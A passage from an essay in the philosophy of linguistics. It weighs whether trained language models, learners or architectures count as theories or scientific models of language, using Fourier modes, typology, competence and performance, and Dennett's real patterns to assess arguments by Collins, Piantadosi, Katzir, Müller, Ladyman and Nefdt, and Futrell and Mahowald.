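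Collins thinks the models are not theories, because their internal terms are as arbitrary as those of a Fourier series or a Taylor expansion. The polynomial above is the start of a Taylor expansion, and its terms correspond to nothing in gravity. But the terms of a general method are not always arbitrary.

Suppose a guitarist pulls a string of length L to one side, and a camera photographs it just before release. A Fourier series can fit its shape:

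y(x) = b₁ sin(πx/L) + b₂ sin(2πx/L) + b₃ sin(3πx/L) + …

Here x is the distance along the string, y is how far the string is from its resting position, and the b's are the sizes of the terms. Each term is also a mode, a way the string can vibrate on its own. In the first mode the whole string swings as one arc, and in the second its two halves swing in opposite directions. After release, each term rises and falls at its own steady rate. Someone who has fitted the photograph and measured the string's lowest frequency can therefore calculate the string's shape at any later moment, ignoring the gradual loss of energy.

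The terms also predict what happens if the guitarist rests a finger lightly on the string's midpoint. This stops the odd-numbered modes, which move there, but not the even-numbered ones, which do not. If the guitarist plucked the string a quarter of the way along, the second term is about a third as large as the first, so the second mode keeps sounding and the note rises an octave. If the guitarist plucked it in the middle, the even terms are all zero, so the string falls silent.

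With enough terms, the same kind of series can fit the outline of an island as closely as anyone likes. But if the sea rises by a metre, the terms do not help to predict the new coastline, which depends on the height of the land. No tide or storm affects just one term, and a new breakwater at a single spot changes almost all of them.

So Collins cannot infer that a network's terms are arbitrary just because the method is general, but a good fit does not show that they are meaningful either. Physicists know that the string's terms are modes because they know how strings move. A polynomial could have fitted the same photograph, but its terms would not correspond to separate vibrations. To show that a network's internal variables correspond to something in language, researchers have to use them to predict what happens in changed cases.

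A network's individual parameters are arbitrary in one harmless sense. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every output the same, just as renaming "noun phrase" throughout a grammar leaves its sentences the same. But the directions that Hao and Linzen found for grammatical number let them predict how BERT would respond to a change, so they behave like modes of the network. They may not also be like modes of English, because speakers might keep track of number in some other way. The best evidence that they are would be a successful prediction about speakers that nobody could have made from the network's outputs alone.

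### Which part is the theory?

In 2024 the psychologists Ambridge and Blything made a claim like Piantadosi's about a language model that had predicted students' judgments of verbs. They wrote that "the model is the theory", but later in the article they called the computer code the theory. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, objects that this mixes two levels. Programmers know what the code does but not what the trained network does, because that also depends on the training text.

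Müller denies that either one is a theory of language, because a theory contains descriptive and explanatory statements about its subject and a network contains none. He imagines a perfect replica of someone's brain, which would use language exactly as that person does. The replica would be a masterpiece of engineering, but linguists would still have to work out how it produced its sentences. McCloskey made the same point about networks that read aloud. This is a strong objection to the idea that correct predictions are enough to make something a theory. Networks can still be useful to theorists, since linguists can train them on any text they choose and test them for as long as they like. Müller admits in a footnote that calling such research irrelevant to linguistics was hyperbole.

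If someone uses "theory" more broadly, the strength of the flexibility argument depends on whether the word refers to a trained network, a learner or a whole class of networks. A trained network is not flexible at all, and Piantadosi says that such a model is no longer "anything goes". Its faults as a theory are instead that even a small one takes billions of bits to write down and that it offers no account of languages that were not in its training text.

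In a 2022 paper that Piantadosi cites with approval, Marco Baroni treated network architectures as linguistic theories. On this view, each architecture has its own biases, so no network starts as a blank slate, and comparing two architectures is a way of comparing two theories. Piantadosi makes a similar argument. A simple three-layer network can approximate any function, but it predicts text poorly, and LSTMs do not do as well as transformers. Researchers can then look for the assumption that explains the difference in performance.

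An architecture's assumptions may have little to do with language. A transformer could outperform an LSTM merely because it trains faster on the same hardware and so processes more text. To treat the result as a comparison of linguistic theories, researchers would have to match the two models' training and identify the bias responsible for any remaining difference.

Collins's argument is most convincing about the class of all transformers, which is no more a theory of English than the class of all polynomials is a theory of gravity. But Piantadosi's reply concerns trained networks and learners, so the two are partly arguing about different things. Piantadosi's conclusions also need separate support, because the case against innate grammar rests on what a learner lacked at the start, while the claim that the parameters embody a theory concerns the trained network. Successfully arguing against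 innate grammar would not establish that claim, since a learner without innate grammar could produce a network that nobody can interpret.

### Missing languages and improbable sentences

Katzir, a linguist who has long opposed Piantadosi's claim, describes linguistic competence as a computer program and Universal Grammar as the programming language and learning algorithm that all humans are born with (Katzir 2026). On this view, a trained network should be compared with a speaker's program, and a learner with Universal Grammar. Katzir's main objections to language models are divided between these two comparisons.

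One objection is that a theory of human linguistic cognition has to explain typology, the pattern of similarities and differences among the world's languages. To check whether every dog barks, or whether some, most or no dogs do, one need only look at dogs. One could invent a word "blick" such that "blick dogs bark" means that there are more dogs than barking animals, and checking that sentence would require counting other barking animals, such as seals. Linguists know of no language with such a word in the position of "every", although the verb "outnumber" expresses the same idea. If a neural learner acquired "blick" as readily as "every", that learner would not help to explain why languages lack such a word.

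Piantadosi answers that many supposed universals have exceptions, and that weak biases can produce strong tendencies over many generations. Suppose that in each generation 2 percent of the languages with some pattern A change to pattern B, while 0.2 percent of the languages with B change to A. In the long run, about 91 percent of languages will have B, although nearly every generation of learners reproduces what it hears. So a learner can explain why A is rare without excluding it. But a defender of neural learners still has to show that they have the right weak biases, which for words like "blick" requires testing the learners.

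Even if networks contain typological generalizations, linguists may need a theory to find them. Müller points out that researchers found grammatical dependencies in the internal states of language models because they already had the concept of dependency, which Lucien Tesnière had developed decades earlier. Müller doubts that anyone could extract generalizations across languages from a network without knowing what to look for.

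Katzir's other objection is that a language model does not separate ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones, as a good theory of a speaker's knowledge should. The model gives each string a single probability, which can be low for either reason. Experimenters get around this by comparing sentences that differ only in their grammar. But someone who already knows the grammar has to construct those pairs, so the network does not sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical on its own.

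Katzir also distinguishes competence, what speakers know, from performance, what they manage to do with it. Most people lose track of "The nurse the doctor the lawyer sued married resigned", but with pencil and paper they can work out that the lawyer sued the doctor, who married the nurse, so it was their memory that failed and not their grammar. Fox and Katzir argued in 2024 that a language model has no such distinction and therefore cannot be a scientific theory. Müller rightly answers that by this reasoning usage-based construction grammar, whose proponents reject the distinction, would not be a theory either. A theory that omits a real distinction is wrong, but it is still a theory.

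Futrell and Mahowald argue that networks do have a distinction between competence and performance. Researchers can separate the information in a network's internal states from the final step that turns it into an output, and those states may contain information that the network fails to use correctly in its output. Futrell and Mahowald add that linguists know human competence only by inferring it from performance. The objection that networks lack the distinction is also weaker against current chatbots than against GPT-2, because writing out intermediate steps can improve a chatbot's answer without any change in its parameters.

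### Models of what is possible

Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, leave aside whether language models are theories and argue that they are scientific models. It is easier to qualify as a model than as a theory, because scientists accept models that are incomplete, idealized or uninformative about mechanisms. A good model should capture some of what Ladyman and Nefdt call modal structure, which includes what could happen or would happen in other circumstances, as well as what does happen. Kepler's model of the planets contains no forces, but it implies that Venus must go through a full set of phases, like the Moon, because Venus's orbit lies inside the Earth's. Newton's model captures more because it includes the force that bends the orbits.

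Ladyman and Nefdt consider language models good models of the texts they train on and decent models of language learning, though under conditions quite unlike a child's. They are cautiously optimistic about them as models of language itself. As evidence, they cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. The network was right 99 percent of the time overall, and 82 percent of the time when four misleading nouns stood between the subject and the verb. Ladyman and Nefdt compare language models to early thermometers, which measured temperature reliably decades before physicists knew what temperature was.

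The philosopher Gabe Dupre objected that usage is a poor guide to competence. For example, people write "Met Poppy at the office", although generative linguists think English grammar requires sentences to have a subject. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that predicting words is unlikely to reveal the mechanisms behind speech. But they argue that usage must contain some information about competence, since otherwise most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant to language.

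Their position survives the flexibility argument because they judge fixed, trained networks by their predictions, and partly because their standard is low. They allow that even Earth-centered astronomy captures some modal structure, and by the same standard so does a table of word frequencies. They place language models "somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models". The word "possible" is also ambiguous. A network trained on English can capture which English sentences are possible, but generative linguists want to know which languages are possible, which is a question about learners.

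### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald treat grammar, rather than the network, as the theory, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of real patterns. Dennett imagines aliens who can predict from atomic physics that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but who have no idea that a person wants coffee. Their predictions may be perfect, but they are missing something real. A description of the person's beliefs and desires is far shorter, and it also predicts what the person would do if the shop were closed. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it makes this kind of compression and prediction possible, whatever mechanism produces it.

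A number can have a pattern in the same sense. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an example from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, the fraction 3227/555. It equals 5.8144144144…, with the 144 repeating forever. Anyone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth digit after the decimal point is 4 without calculating the digits before it.

Subject agreement is less regular, but the rule still compresses English. Suppose that singular and plural verbs are equally common, so that recording which one a speaker uses takes 1 bit without the rule. Speakers choose the right verb in about 85 percent of difficult sentences, so with the rule, recording their choices in those sentences takes only about 0.61 bits per verb, even if the cause of the errors is unknown. A full description of the brain or network producing the verbs might predict the errors too, but it would be far longer. On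 this account, linguists have no reason to discard the concept of a subject if the mechanism behind agreement turns out to be messy.

In *The language of real patterns* (2026), a commentary on the article, Nefdt and Ladyman doubt that Dennett's idea supports this picture. Dennett's example was the Game of Life, played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce gliders, groups of five live cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows only that gliders move this way can predict that a glider with a clear path will be 100 squares further along its diagonal after 400 steps.

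In this example, complicated behavior emerges from simple, discrete rules. Futrell and Mahowald describe the reverse, in which tidy grammar emerges from messy circuits. Nefdt and Ladyman suggest that formal grammar might instead describe the underlying rules, as generative linguists believe. They also ask whether the patterns are in people's speech or in their minds.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably no single thing in the brain that corresponds to this belief. The concept of belief still helps to predict what they do. This answers the first objection, because a real pattern can have a messy basis, but only research on brains can settle whether language has one.

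A pattern in a language may not be a rule in its speakers' minds. According to Zipf's law, the second most common word in a long text occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. We can use this pattern to compress word counts and predict those of new texts, but no speaker chooses words by following it. Agreement may likewise be a real pattern in English without being a rule that speakers represent. To learn whether they represent it, linguists need other kinds of evidence, such as which mistakes people make and how long they take to read a sentence.

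Millière, in another commentary, finds the notion of a real pattern too broad for a related reason. Many statistical regularities count as real patterns, but a grammar traditionally specifies the steps by which speakers build and transform structures. Millière wants researchers to test whether networks carry out those steps. Futrell and Mahowald welcome such tests but expect less clear answers, since a brain or a network may follow a grammatical algorithm only approximately.
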